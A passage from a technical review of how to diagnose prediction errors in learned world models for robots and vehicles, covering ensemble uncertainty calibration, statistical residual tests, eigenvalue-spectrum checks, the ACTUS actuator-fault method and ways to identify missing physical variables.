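A penalty or an alarm threshold also depends on the size of the ensemble's disagreement. Singh examined this by rebuilding the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot, and testing the ensemble from its follow-up, RWM-U. That ensemble has five small output networks on top of one large shared network, and RWM-U subtracts their disagreement from the reward.

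If prediction errors follow a Gaussian distribution with the stated standard deviation, the average absolute error is 0.80 times that standard deviation. In the rebuilt shared-network ensembles, the average error after 100 steps was 10.5 times the spread. Singh then trained five complete networks independently, which should make their mistakes less alike. The ratio fell to 5.2, still far above 0.80.

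Part of this gap comes from how the rollout is run. The standard procedure averages the members' predictions at every step and feeds the average back to all of them. The spread at step 100 therefore reflects only one step of disagreement, while the error has built up over 100 steps. Singh also let each member continue from its own predictions. The table shows the share of errors within one standard deviation over 100 steps.

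| Ensemble | Average fed back | Separate rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Released RWM-U model | 4.6% | 33% |
| Rebuilt, shared network | 8.2% | 46% |
| Rebuilt, independent networks | 15.3% | 60% |

Independent networks with separate rollouts come fairly close to 68%, but the results for the rebuilt models come from only four stretches of data in two recordings. In a larger test with 20 stretches and three independent networks, the share was 48%. The released model may have been trained on the recordings used to test it, so its figures could be too favorable.

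The spread was too narrow even after a single step, when errors cannot yet have accumulated. For the independent networks, the mean squared error after one step was 2.6 times what the spread implied. By the decomposition above, noise, shared bias or both could explain the excess, and the spread cannot show which.

Disagreement was much better at ranking errors. In the released model, its rank correlation with total error was 0.90 over 100-step rollouts. Both quantities tend to grow during a rollout, which could produce a high correlation on its own, but disagreement also ranked the errors better than the step count did.

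A planner can compensate for a constant error in the size of the spread by changing $\lambda$. But in the released model, the factor needed to correct the spread rose from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps, so no single $\lambda$ is right for every rollout length. Fitting a separate factor for each length brought the released model close to 68%. On recordings that the rebuilt models had not trained on, this method succeeded in only 72 of 180 checks. Singh did not train any policies, so how these errors affect the robot's behaviour is unknown.

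### Are current measures of ignorance incomplete?

Many ensembles estimate noise as well as ignorance. Each member predicts an average outcome $f$ and a noise variance $v$, usually by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln v + \frac{(y-f)^2}{2v}.$$

For a fixed $f$, the average loss is lowest when

$$v = \mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2] = \sigma^2 + (m-f)^2.$$

The predicted noise therefore includes the squared bias. The usual method estimates the noise as the average of $v$ over the members, and the ignorance as the variance of their mean predictions. A mistake that all the members share raises the estimated noise and leaves the estimated ignorance unchanged.

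Jiménez and colleagues argue from this that current measures of ignorance are fundamentally incomplete. In the earlier steep-curve example, disagreement stayed low where the estimated noise was too high. A reader of those estimates would wrongly conclude that more data could not help.

Jiménez and colleagues also argue that disagreement within an ensemble captures only part of the variance. The members of a standard ensemble all train on the same data, so their spread reflects random starting weights and data order, but not how the predictions would change with a different sample of data. To measure the full variance, they drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The spread of a standard ten-member ensemble was smaller than the variance across all 200 networks. Training each member on a different resample of one dataset partly corrected this, but the estimate was still too low.

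The main reply is that better models remove the problem. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) give this reply in *JUCAL* to a similar objection by Kirchhof and colleagues. They accept that an ensemble of straight lines fitted to a curve would count its misfit as noise, but they attribute this to choosing too simple a model.

Jiménez and colleagues accept this point. They are concerned about the bias that remains because training data are finite and because engineers use regularisation, which constrains a network to stop it from fitting noise. Heiss and colleagues acknowledge that too much regularisation usually makes an ensemble overestimate noise and underestimate ignorance. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much bias remains in practice, which will vary by model and dataset.

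A larger network helps with a blind spot only if the inputs contain the missing feature. It could learn a complicated effect of steering, but it could not recover grip from images that do not show it. In the 10-dimensional example, even perfectly flexible ensemble members would agree on a noise variance of 6 along $b$, although only 1 of that is noise and the other 5 comes from the hidden factor.

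Recalibrating the ensemble does not solve this either. JUCAL, a method for classifiers, fits one constant to scale the noise estimate and another to scale the differences between members. The second constant has no effect when the members give the same answer.

### Using disagreement in a diagnosis

Disagreement is still a good guide to where more data would help, as Plan2Explore shows. It can also rank predictions by their likely error, provided an engineer has checked the ranking on the kinds of states and actions the planner will use. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating any such estimate as a lower bound on ignorance and measuring bias separately on held-out data.

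An engineer can make the ensemble sensitive to a suspected blind spot by giving its members different inputs. Suppose all five braking predictors train on mostly dry roads and a few icy ones, and two of them also receive recent accelerometer readings. After the car begins to slide, those two predict a reduction of 0.20 and the other three still predict about 0.78. The standard deviation is then 0.32 instead of 0.016. This works only for features that some member can detect and that varied in its training data.

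Disagreement is most informative alongside the actual residual, once the outcome is known:

| Residual | Disagreement | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Wide | Thin coverage | Collect data there and retrain |
| Large | Narrow | Noise or a mistake that all members share | Repeat the action from the same state |
| Small | Wide | The average happened to be close | Do not rely on the prediction yet |
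| Small | Narrow | The model is accurate in this situation | Test situations that the recordings lack |

Large residuals deserve the closest study when the ensemble members nearly agree. Plan2Explore gives the agent little reward for revisiting the states where this happens, and a penalty based on disagreement does not steer the planner away from them. The full residual vectors from those states are the ones to test for structure.

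## Testing the errors for low-dimensional structure

Tests for structure in the residuals differ in how much they assume. A test for correlation over time needs little more than residuals that centre on zero in normal operation. A test for one suspected fault also needs the noise covariance and a prediction of how that fault would change the residuals, but it can detect faults that hardly affect the total error.

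### Correlation over time

If a model with memory has learned everything that past observations reveal, its one-step residuals are white, or uncorrelated over time. For a single series of $n$ residuals, the Ljung–Box test combines several time lags in one statistic:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k},$$

where $\hat\rho_k$ is the measured correlation between residuals $k$ steps apart. For white residuals, $Q$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $h$ degrees of freedom, so an engineer can look up how rarely chance alone gives such a large value.

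Many extensions of this test to vectors need far more time steps than dimensions, which is inconvenient for a latent state of 192 numbers. Zambon and Alippi (2022), in *AZ-whiteness test*, use only signs instead. If two successive residual vectors point in similar directions, their inner product is positive. For $T$ residuals from one run, the part of their statistic that concerns time is

$$C = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T-1}}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{sgn}\big(r_t^\top r_{t+1}\big).$$

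$C$ is approximately standard normal if the residuals are independent and equally likely to fall on either side of any plane through zero. If 101 residuals form 100 neighbouring pairs, and 65 of those have a positive product, then $C = (65-35)/10 = 3$. Under those assumptions, a value at least that far from zero occurs only about three times in 1,000. The approximation still holds if the noise level changes from step to step, and a few huge errors cannot dominate the result.

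The full test also compares neighbouring sensors. Zambon and Alippi applied it to artificial data from a sensor network, for which they knew the best possible predictor. The table shows the results of the time part of the test for that predictor and four trained networks. A small p-value is evidence of correlation.

| Predictor | Mean absolute error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.319 | 0.354 |
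| Gated graph network | 0.321 | 0.005 |
| Graph WaveNet | 0.323 | 0.705 |
| Diffusion convolutional network | 0.327 | 0.533 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.384 | < 0.001 |

The most accurate trained network has correlated residuals, while two less accurate ones pass the correlation test. The test therefore detects problems that the size of the error does not reveal, but passing it does not show that a model is the best possible. *Assessment of Spatio-Temporal Predictors in the Presence of Missing and Heterogeneous Data* (Zambon and Alippi, 2023) also computes the statistic separately for each sensor and time interval, which helps locate the correlation.

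A constant offset, such as the car's speed error on the icy patch, also makes the products of neighbouring errors positive, so the test detects it. Subtracting the average error over that slide would remove the offset, so it is safer to subtract the average over normal runs.

These tests also require one-step residuals. Suppose the true system is $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t$ plus noise of variance 1, and the model matches this rule exactly. The error of a two-step prediction is the latest noise term plus 0.9 times the one before it. Successive two-step errors share a noise term, so their correlation is $0.9/1.81 \approx 0.50$ even though the model is correct.

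Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, trained a predictor on this system. Its squared error was 0.998 after one step and 5.10 after sixteen, almost exactly what the noise alone produces. If another direction of the same state had a coefficient of 0, the squared error in that direction would stay at 1. A perfect model's sixteen-step errors would then have about five times as much variance in one direction as in the other, which could be mistaken for evidence of a missing factor.

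If a model's residuals are correlated because it has no memory, giving it a longer history can greatly improve its predictions. Wang and colleagues also simulated a point moving around a circle and gave the model only the point's horizontal position, with a little noise. A network that received the current position had an error of 0.778 after sixteen steps. When the network received the last eight positions, the error was 0.056, even with ordinary one-step training.

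### Predicting the residuals

An engineer can test the orthogonality principle by training a second model to predict the residuals from the inputs. *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models* (2015) develops such tests for linear regression and notes that different second models are suited to finding different faults. For example, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, is a good choice for finding non-linear patterns.

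Scheidegger, Londschien and Bühlmann (2025), in *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models*, derived a p-value for a class of models that economists use to estimate causal effects. For a frozen world model, the procedure simplifies to three steps:

1. Divide the recordings into two parts. On the first part, train any learner to predict a component of the residual from the model's inputs. Scale and clip its output to lie between −1 and 1, and call the result $w(x)$.
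2. On the second part, compute
$$T = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w(x_i)^2\,r_i^2}}.$$
3. If the inputs do not predict the residuals, $T$ is approximately standard normal. A large positive value is evidence that they do.

Suppose $w$ and the residual have a correlation of 0.15 over 400 held-out steps. Then $T$ is about $0.15 \times \sqrt{400} = 3$, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. This is strong evidence, even though $w$ explains only about 2% of the squared error. The second model doesn't have to be accurate, because a poor one makes detection less likely without causing more false alarms.

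For a whole latent state, $w$ can predict the full vector, and the inner product $w(x_i)^\top r_i$ replaces the ordinary product, giving one test instead of 192. The formula assumes independent samples, but neighbouring steps are not independent. The engineer should keep complete runs together when splitting the data, sum the products within each run, and estimate the uncertainty from how much these sums vary between runs. Scheidegger and colleagues provide a version for such grouped data.

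If the test succeeds, the second model can also be used to correct the first. *Discrepancy Modeling Framework* (2022) distinguishes two ways to do this. One adds a learned term to the equations for how the state changes, and the other corrects the predicted state afterwards.

The test cannot find a hidden factor that is unrelated to the inputs, such as the one in the 10-dimensional example.

### The eigenvalue spectrum

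To find a factor of that sort, an engineer can compute the eigenvalues of the residuals' covariance matrix and look for one that is larger than noise alone would produce in a finite sample. If the noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the eigenvalues from $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions fall approximately between

$$\sigma^2\Big(1-\sqrt{d/n}\Big)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2\Big(1+\sqrt{d/n}\Big)^2.$$

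These limits come from the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result of random-matrix theory for large $n$ and $d$. With unit noise and 1,000 samples, the upper edge is $1.1^2 = 1.21$ in 10 dimensions and $2^2 = 4$ in 1,000 dimensions. An eigenvalue of 3.5 in 1,000 dimensions would therefore not be evidence of structure.

A hidden factor can also be too weak to detect. If it adds variance $s^2$ along one direction, its eigenvalue rises above the noise edge only when $s^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2\sqrt{d/n}$. The table gives both limits for unit noise.

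| Dimensions | Samples | Noise eigenvalues | Smallest visible $s^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.10 |
| 192 | 1,000 | 0.32 to 2.07 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 to 4 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 0.56 to 1.56 | 0.25 |

The hidden factor in the earlier example had $s^2 = 5$ and would be visible in every row. A factor with $s^2 = 0.5$ would be visible in 10 dimensions but not in 1,000, unless the engineer collected more samples. In the 10-dimensional case, the largest noise eigenvalue varies by a few hundredths from sample to sample, so an eigenvalue of 1.22, just above the edge, would not be convincing evidence of a factor.

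#### Correlated samples

The standard formula assumes that samples are independent. If each noise value has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, 1,000 consecutive samples constrain the covariance about as well as 105 independent ones. In 10 dimensions, this raises the edge from 1.21 to roughly 1.7, so an engineer who used the standard formula would mistake ordinary noise for a missing factor. It therefore makes sense to test the residuals for whiteness first. If they fail, the engineer can keep only samples far enough apart in time to be nearly uncorrelated.

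#### Noise of unequal size

Latent noise is rarely equal in all directions. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) describes LeWorldModel's latent states with a simple model in which every direction has variance 1 at every step. If the dynamics multiply a direction by $a$ at each step, the predictable part has variance $a^2$ and the noise has variance $1-a^2$. The noise variance is 0.02 for a direction with $a = 0.99$ and 0.96 for one with $a = 0.2$. The residual covariance of a perfect model would therefore have one eigenvalue 48 times as large as another.

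A common way to find the noise edge from the data is to shuffle each coordinate's values separately over time and recompute the eigenvalues. This breaks the relationships between coordinates, but it also mixes noisy moments with quiet ones. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) explains why shuffling can fail badly when the noise varies in size. It proposes leaving every entry of the residual table in place and flipping its sign with probability one half. The engineer repeats this many times and checks whether the real table's largest singular value (in effect, the square root of its largest eigenvalue) exceeds those of the altered tables. For independent, roughly symmetric noise, sign-flipping controls the false-alarm rate even if every entry has a different variance.

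Suppose the noise in the 10-dimensional example has variance 6 in one coordinate and 1 in the others. Reversing signs doesn't change these variances, so the largest eigenvalue is about 6 in both the real and altered tables, and the test raises no alarm. Suppose instead that a hidden factor with $s^2 = 5$ affects all ten coordinates equally, giving each a variance of 1.5. With 1,000 samples, the largest eigenvalue falls from about 6 in the real table to about 1.8 in the altered ones, so the test detects the factor.

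However, the method would miss a hidden factor that affects only one coordinate, because its effect looks the same as more noise in that coordinate. Noise that is correlated over time or between coordinates can cause false alarms, because random sign changes remove those correlations from the altered tables.

*Network Signflip Parallel Analysis for Selecting the Embedding Dimension* (2025) also mentions rescaling the residuals as a remedy. For a world model, an engineer can estimate the noise covariance $\Sigma_0$ from runs in which the model is known to work and multiply the new residuals by $\Sigma_0^{-1/2}$. If nothing has changed, the rescaled residuals have unit variance in every direction. The estimate of $\Sigma_0$ has its own sampling error, which raises the edge from 1.21 to about 1.33 if the estimate also comes from 1,000 samples in 10 dimensions. This comparison can detect changes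 since the baseline runs but not a blind spot already present in them.

#### When the tests disagree

Some faults affect only one or two of the three results, which helps narrow down the cause. The table applies only if each fault is strong enough to detect.

| Fault | Residuals correlated over time | Inputs predict residuals | Eigenvalue above the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden factor with a new random value at each step | No | No | Yes |
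| Hidden factor that changes slowly, such as grip | Yes | Only if the inputs include the past | Yes, over enough drives |
| Wrong coefficient for an action that varies randomly | No | Yes | Yes |

### Patterns chosen in advance

A spectrum test searches every direction, so noise has many chances to produce a large eigenvalue. An engineer who has a particular pattern in mind can project the residuals onto it and ignore the rest. Kazlauskaite (2026), in *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems*, used this approach for physical models that scientists fit to measurements. For a pattern $\varphi$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the statistic is

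$$Z = \frac{\sum_t r_t\,\varphi(x_t)}{\sigma\sqrt{\sum_t \varphi(x_t)^2}},$$

where $x_t$ is the place of measurement $t$. $Z$ is standard normal if the residuals contain only noise. Kazlauskaite tested 13 smooth patterns, including waves and simple polynomials, and adjusted the threshold for the number of patterns.

In one experiment, a model of diffusion had the wrong form, but its systematic error was only 0.57 times the noise level, so the typical residual was $\sqrt{1+0.57^2} \approx 1.15$ times that level. Under a common rule, a model passes if its typical residual is at most 1.5 times the noise level, and this model passed in every run. Yet one of its predictions near the boundary was wrong by 15.3%.

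A chi-squared test on the total squared error did detect the fault, because it added up evidence from all 501 measurements. A sequential version of the pattern test typically needed only about 45 measurements. It treats each pattern as a bet against pure noise and raises an alarm when the average winnings reach 20 times the stake, which keeps the false-alarm rate below 5% however often the scientist checks the results.

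The guarantee requires a fixed model and measurements that were not used to fit it. An error that resembles none of the chosen patterns goes undetected.

Total error can also hide faults in models that learn a matrix to advance their latent state. Each eigenvector of the matrix corresponds to a quantity that the real system should multiply by a fixed number at every step. In *Understanding Latent-Dimension Scaling in Dynamical-System Learning through Spectral Reliability*, Sakata, Miyauchi and Kawahara (2026) measure how far each quantity departs from this rule, relative to the quantity's size. This check can expose false patterns of motion that appear even as the total one-step error falls.

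### ACTUS and changes in how commands are executed

For some faults, the world model itself can supply the pattern. *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots that do not carry out commands exactly as given. For example, a slipped joint may make the arm move 10 degrees away from the intended direction. The world model receives the original command, so it predicts the wrong result.

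The ACTUS method describes such a change with a few numbers, $\delta$. For movements in a plane there are four, covering rotation, overall strength, unequal strength along the two axes, and shear. For movements in space there are six, covering strength along three axes and rotation about them. The program can change the command by any $\delta$ and ask the frozen model what would happen. The derivatives of the predicted latent state with respect to $\delta$ form a matrix $J_t$ with one column for each kind of change. For a small change, the residual is then

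$$r_t \approx J_t\,\delta + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the model's usual error, with covariance $\Sigma_t$. In a latent space of 192 dimensions, a change in a planar robot can therefore move the residual only within the four directions given by the columns of $J_t$.

#### The test

ACTUS projects each residual onto these columns and gives less weight to noisy directions. With the weighted columns $W_t = \Sigma_t^{-1} J_t$, it computes

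$$s_t = W_t^\top r_t, \qquad F_t = W_t^\top J_t.$$

The score $s_t$ has mean $F_t\delta$ and covariance $F_t$. Over a window of $n$ steps, the program adds the scores to get $S$ and the matrices to get $F$, and computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{S^\top F^{-1} S}{\kappa}.$$

The constant $\kappa$, fitted to normal runs, allows for the fact that the model's errors are not perfectly white. Without a fault, $\Lambda$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom, where $K$ is the number of columns. To see why, note that $S$ is approximately Gaussian with mean $F\delta$ and covariance $\kappa F$. Multiplying it by $F^{-1/2}/\sqrt{\kappa}$ gives $K$ independent numbers of variance 1, and $\Lambda$ is the sum of their squares. A fault shifts their means, and the sum of the squared means is the noncentrality

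$$\lambda = \frac{\delta^\top F\,\delta}{\kappa}.$$

A small example has two latent dimensions, one possible change and $\kappa = 1$. Let $J = (1, 1)^\top$, let the noise variances be 1 and 4, and suppose the residual is $(2, 1)$. The score is $S = 2 + 1/4 = 2.25$, and $F = 1 + 1/4 = 1.25$. The statistic is $2.25^2/1.25 = 4.05$, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. The total squared error, weighted in the same way, is $4 + 1/4 = 4.25$, which is below the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom, so only the projection raises an alarm. The estimated change is $S/F = 1.8$.

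#### Why total error is weaker

Detectors are often compared by their AUROC, the chance that a random faulty window scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. A normal $\Lambda$ has mean $K$ and variance $2K$, while a faulty one has mean $K+\lambda$ and variance $2K+4\lambda$. The difference between them therefore has mean $\lambda$ and variance $4(K+\lambda)$. Treating it as Gaussian gives

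$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\lambda}{2\sqrt{K+\lambda}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

With 4 possible changes, 20 steps and a noncentrality of 6, the AUROC is $\Phi(6/(2\sqrt{10}))$, or about 0.83. The total error over the same 20 steps in 200 latent dimensions is a sum of 4,000 squared numbers, so the same signal gives an AUROC of $\Phi(6/(2\sqrt{4006}))$, or about 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

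A fault can lower the total error. Suppose the model's usual error along one column is 0.5 and the fault adds −0.4. The squared error then falls from 0.25 to 0.01. ACTUS avoids this problem by estimating the usual error from normal runs and subtracting it. But a weakened motor can also lower the total error, because the robot moves less and the model makes smaller errors on small movements. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) describes an ordinary kind of fault detector, which raises an alarm when a residual exceeds a threshold. Such a detector could miss both faults.

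#### The statistical local approach

ACTUS adapts the statistical local approach, a control engineering method that Benveniste, Basseville and Moustakides set out in 1987. In the original method, engineers differentiate a physical model with respect to its own parameters and test whether the residuals match a small change in those parameters. *A Kalman Filtering approach of improved precision for fault diagnosis* (2013) describes a global chi-squared test to establish that some parameter has changed, followed by tests to identify which one. ACTUS replaces the physical model with a learned one and uses parameters that describe a change to the model's action input.

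#### Results

Li and colleagues tested ACTUS with released versions of LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, in TwoRoom it moves between two rooms, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube. Across 254 changes, with windows of 20 steps, the measured AUROC differed from the formula's value by at most 0.05. ACTUS had an AUROC up to 0.38 higher than total error did. For the weakest changes, total error had an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.60.

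After an alarm, ACTUS estimates the change and applies its inverse to later commands. If the arm turns every movement 10 degrees to the left, ACTUS aims 10 degrees to the right. The world model's weights stay the same. The table shows the resulting success rates. The last column is for a planner that received the true change at the first point where ACTUS could have corrected for it.

| Task | No fault | Fault, no correction | Fault, with ACTUS | Fault, true change known |
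|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.873 | 0.650 | 0.862 | 0.864 |
| Cube | 0.520 | 0.378 | 0.432 | 0.440 |

ACTUS came close to the informed planner on both tasks, so errors in its estimates had little effect. On Cube, most of the remaining loss came from the steps before the correction and from commands that exceeded the permitted range. In TwoRoom, the faults hardly affected success, so there was nothing to recover. Five methods that retrained parts of the model during operation gained at most 2.3 percentage points, and four of them did worse than no correction. They may have changed the predictor to compensate for a fault in the actuator.

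These success rates depend on pooling data from 50 episodes with the same fault. Pooling would suit a fleet of robots with a shared miscalibration better than one robot whose joint has just slipped. On Cube, a single robot running its episodes one after another achieved 86% of the informed planner's gain within sixteen episodes.

With DINO-WM, the method also raised success under faults from 0.540 to 0.720 on PushT and from 0.359 to 0.429 on Cube.

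Li and colleagues then trained LeWorldModel on camera images from a real robot arm and gave its base joint a hidden offset of 10 degrees. The joint sensors showed nothing unusual. ACTUS used the wrist camera's images to estimate a rotation of 10.1 degrees. Its correction reduced the typical error in reaching a target from 36–38 to 3.0–5.5 millimetres, about the same as the arm's normal variation between repeated movements. The researchers introduced the fault at the motor interface, so the test did not include wear or other side effects of a real slip.

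#### Limits

Part of the model's own error lies along the columns of $J$ and stays constant through a recording session. For example, the lighting or the arm's calibration may differ slightly from day to day. Li and colleagues prove that more episodes from the same session can't remove this uncertainty. Suppose apparent rotation varies between normal sessions with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A real rotation of 2 degrees then has a noncentrality of at most 1, and with one possible change the AUROC can't exceed about 0.64, however many episodes the robot completes.

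On the real arm, the researchers removed the session effect by subtracting a reference recording from the same session. They could record it without the fault because they had added the fault themselves. With a real slip, the reference has to come from before the slip, or subtracting it would remove the fault along with the session effect.

Someone also has to choose the possible changes beforehand. To catch faults outside that set, ACTUS calculates the leftover energy, which is the total weighted error minus the part that the chosen changes explain. In the two-dimensional example, the leftover energy is $4.25 - 4.05 = 0.20$, which doesn't suggest another fault. But the leftover energy includes noise from all the remaining directions, so small faults are hard to detect with it, just as they are with the total error.

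Even a good match does not prove that the chosen change is the cause. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.2 instead of 0.8, a car slows as if its brakes received a quarter of the command. If the list of possible changes includes brake strength, ACTUS would report a strength of 0.25 for both ice and badly worn brakes. It would then try to correct the error by braking four times as hard, which is impossible if the car is already braking fully.

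Some changes on the list can also be hard to tell apart. Rotation and shear have nearly parallel columns in $J$, and ACTUS is most likely to confuse these two. In tests with two possible changes at a time, it correctly named the larger one in 22 of 24 cases on both PushT and TwoRoom, and in 15 of 16 on Cube.

### Controls from real trajectories

A repeatable pattern in the residuals may also come from the latent space rather than from the errors. Min and colleagues found an example when they examined whether a model amplifies its own mistakes. They studied two joint-embedding models, LeWorldModel and PLDM, each on PushT, TwoRoom, Reacher and Cube.

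For each starting state, they ran four action sequences and recorded the prediction errors after five model steps. They then shifted the true latent state $e$ slightly along an error direction $\delta$, in both senses, and measured how much the model's next prediction $f$ changed:

$$G(\delta) = \frac{\|f(e+h\delta) - f(e-h\delta)\|^2}{4h^2\|\delta\|^2}, \qquad h = \tfrac{1}{64}.$$

In all eight combinations, the response was stronger for errors from other action sequences with the same starting state than for errors from different starting states. The models' errors seemed to lie in the directions where they would do the most harm.

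The errors were also concentrated in a few directions. For each action sequence, Min and colleagues took the differences between the real outcomes of the other three sequences. These differences span at most two dimensions out of 192. On average, those dimensions accounted for 22% to 36% of the squared error, compared with 2% to 13% for errors from different starting states. Because the two dimensions change with the starting state, a covariance matrix pooled over many states could easily hide this pattern.

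Min and colleagues then repeated the amplification test with three other sets of directions:

- **Errors from a correct history.** They predicted one step from real past states instead of the model's own earlier predictions. The difference between same-start and different-start directions remained in all eight combinations, but it was clearly smaller in six. Accumulated errors therefore strengthened the effect without being necessary for it.
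- **Real changes.** They used the difference between the real latent states at the start and after five steps, which involves no prediction. The effect appeared in all eight combinations. For LeWorldModel on Reacher, it was about three times as large as for errors from a correct history (0.177 against 0.058), while on PushT it was smaller (0.067 against 0.112).
- **Distance from an average state.** They subtracted the current latent state from the average of an earlier set of recordings. The effect appeared in six combinations, was reversed in one and was unclear in one.

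The amplification therefore extended to many directions associated with the current situation, whether or not they came from a prediction error. These tests were exploratory and used the same starting states, so they do not explain why the models behave this way. In another experiment, removing the part of the error within the two concentrated dimensions weakened the model's response in all eight combinations. But keeping only that part did not strengthen the response in any of them, so the experiment did not show that this part was especially harmful.

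The same control is useful for a spectrum test. An engineer can compute the main directions of the real changes, $z_{t+1} - z_t$, from the same runs and compare them with the main directions of the residuals. If the two sets of directions coincide, the low rank of the residuals is not evidence of a missing feature, because any error in predicting ordinary motion could produce it.

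## Identifying what the model is missing

Tests for structure show that the errors have a pattern, but to repair the model, an engineer also has to work out which feature of the world causes that pattern. One practical way is to group the errors by situation, compare the groups with the errors each candidate variable would produce, and then change one variable while keeping everything else the same. The engineer then supplies whatever seems to be missing and checks whether the errors disappear.

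### Telling ice from worn brakes

During full braking, the car's speed residual is +0.59 metres per second per 0.1-second step, both on ice and with worn brakes that deliver a quarter of the requested force. Grouping the errors by braking strength separates the two causes. Ice limits the reduction in speed to about 0.20 metres per second per step, so it has no effect when the requested reduction is only 0.10, while worn brakes fall short at every setting.

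| Manoeuvre | Residual on ice | Residual with worn brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | +0.59 | +0.59 |
| Gentle braking (0.10 requested) | 0 | +0.075 |
| Coasting | 0 | 0 |

A residual of 0.075 is easy to miss in a single step. If the speed readings have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average residual over 30 steps, or three seconds, is about four standard errors from zero.

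Researchers can start by grouping errors in existing recordings. Lu and colleagues, for example, sorted the faults in their Pong rollouts into problems with object visibility, ball motion and response to actions, and found that the same types recurred across models. But groups usually differ in several ways. Icy roads are also cold and often dark, so errors grouped by temperature or brightness would show much the same pattern as errors grouped by grip. Deliberately changing only one variable avoids this problem.

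In *PhysiCalWorld*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) made such changes in four simulated environments. In PushT they moved the block's centre of mass, which alters how the block turns but not how it looks. In Reacher they varied the damping of the arm's joints. In BeerPong, where a robot bounces a ball off a table into a cup, they varied how much energy the ball loses on contact. In FetchSlide, where a robot strikes a puck, they varied the puck's mass, the friction and the air drag together. They trained DINO-WM on 135 settings of these properties and tested it on 15 new ones.

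They then supplied the missing information in two ways. One model received the true physical values. Another received a short clip of the robot acting in the test scene, which a small network compressed into a single extra input. The table shows the percentage overlap between predicted and real objects in rollouts from the first frame.

| Environment | DINO-WM | Longer recent history | Clip from the scene | True physical values |
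|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 51.5 | 55.9 | 65.1 | 60.9 |
| Reacher | 32.6 | 41.5 | 51.0 | 59.3 |
| BeerPong | 27.7 | 24.8 | 46.3 | 50.3 |
| FetchSlide | 58.6 | 51.0 | 73.8 | 75.8 |

The plain model trained on the same range of settings, so thin coverage is unlikely to explain its extra error. It lacked the values for the current scene. Giving a model the true values tests this diagnosis more cleanly than giving it a clip, because a clip may contain other useful information. On PushT, the clip helped more than the values did.

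A longer history helped in only two environments, since recent frames don't always contain the relevant event. In BeerPong, for example, the damping has no visible effect until the ball hits the table. For the same reason, Luo, He and colleagues note that the clip has to include contact or motion.

They also checked what the extra input encoded. In PushT, clips with similar centres of mass produced similar inputs, while clips with distant ones produced inputs that pointed in opposing directions. This makes it more likely that the improvement came from the property they had varied.

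### Three ways a rollout goes wrong

Researchers often have no candidate variable in mind, so it helps to find out first which part of the model fails. Hansen and Wang did this for a 350-million-parameter world model that follows the design of Dreamer 4. They built a dataset, MMBench2, with 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. It records the true actions and rewards, and every task comes with a working simulator. They trained the model on 200 tasks and held back ten.

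They use the word hallucination for a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what really happens, and they distinguish three types.

- **Perceptual hallucination.** The encoder and decoder redraw an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one. Given a new maze, they may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. The error is present before the model predicts anything.
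- **Action marginalisation.** The predicted future hardly depends on the action, so the model works as a video generator that nobody can steer.
- **Scene divergence.** Over several steps, the rollout drifts into impossible events. In Pong, for instance, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

#### Shuffled actions

An engineer can test for ignored actions with recorded data alone. Hansen and Wang compute the model's one-step error with the true actions, then shuffle the actions among the examples in a batch and compute it again:

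$$R = \frac{\text{error with shuffled actions}}{\text{error with true actions}}.$$

If the model ignores actions, shuffling them makes no difference and $R$ is close to 1. Hansen and Wang count actions as ignored when $R$ is below 1.1.

The ratio can also be low when nothing is wrong with the model. If noise contributes 10 to the squared error and a wrong action adds 0.5, even a perfect model has a ratio of only 10.5/10, or 1.05. Shuffling also changes little if most actions in the batch are alike, or if the actions have no effect at that moment, as when a puck is already sliding. The engineer should therefore run the test in situations where different actions are known to have different results.

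#### Signals of failure

Hansen and Wang also developed three signals that a program can compute during operation, without knowing the real outcome. They designed the first for perceptual hallucination. It decodes the predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures the difference:

$$u_r = \|\hat{z} - \mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(\hat{z}))\|.$$

The other two signals depend on how this model makes predictions, which is by refining random noise into the next latent state over a few steps. Flow instability, $u_f$, measures how much the estimate of the final result still changes in the later steps. It should be large when the past observations and the action do little to constrain the prediction. Inter-seed variance, $u_s$, measures how much predictions from different starting noise differ, and is meant to detect scene divergence. Because busy scenes raise all three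 signals, Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical change in the latent state from one step to the next.

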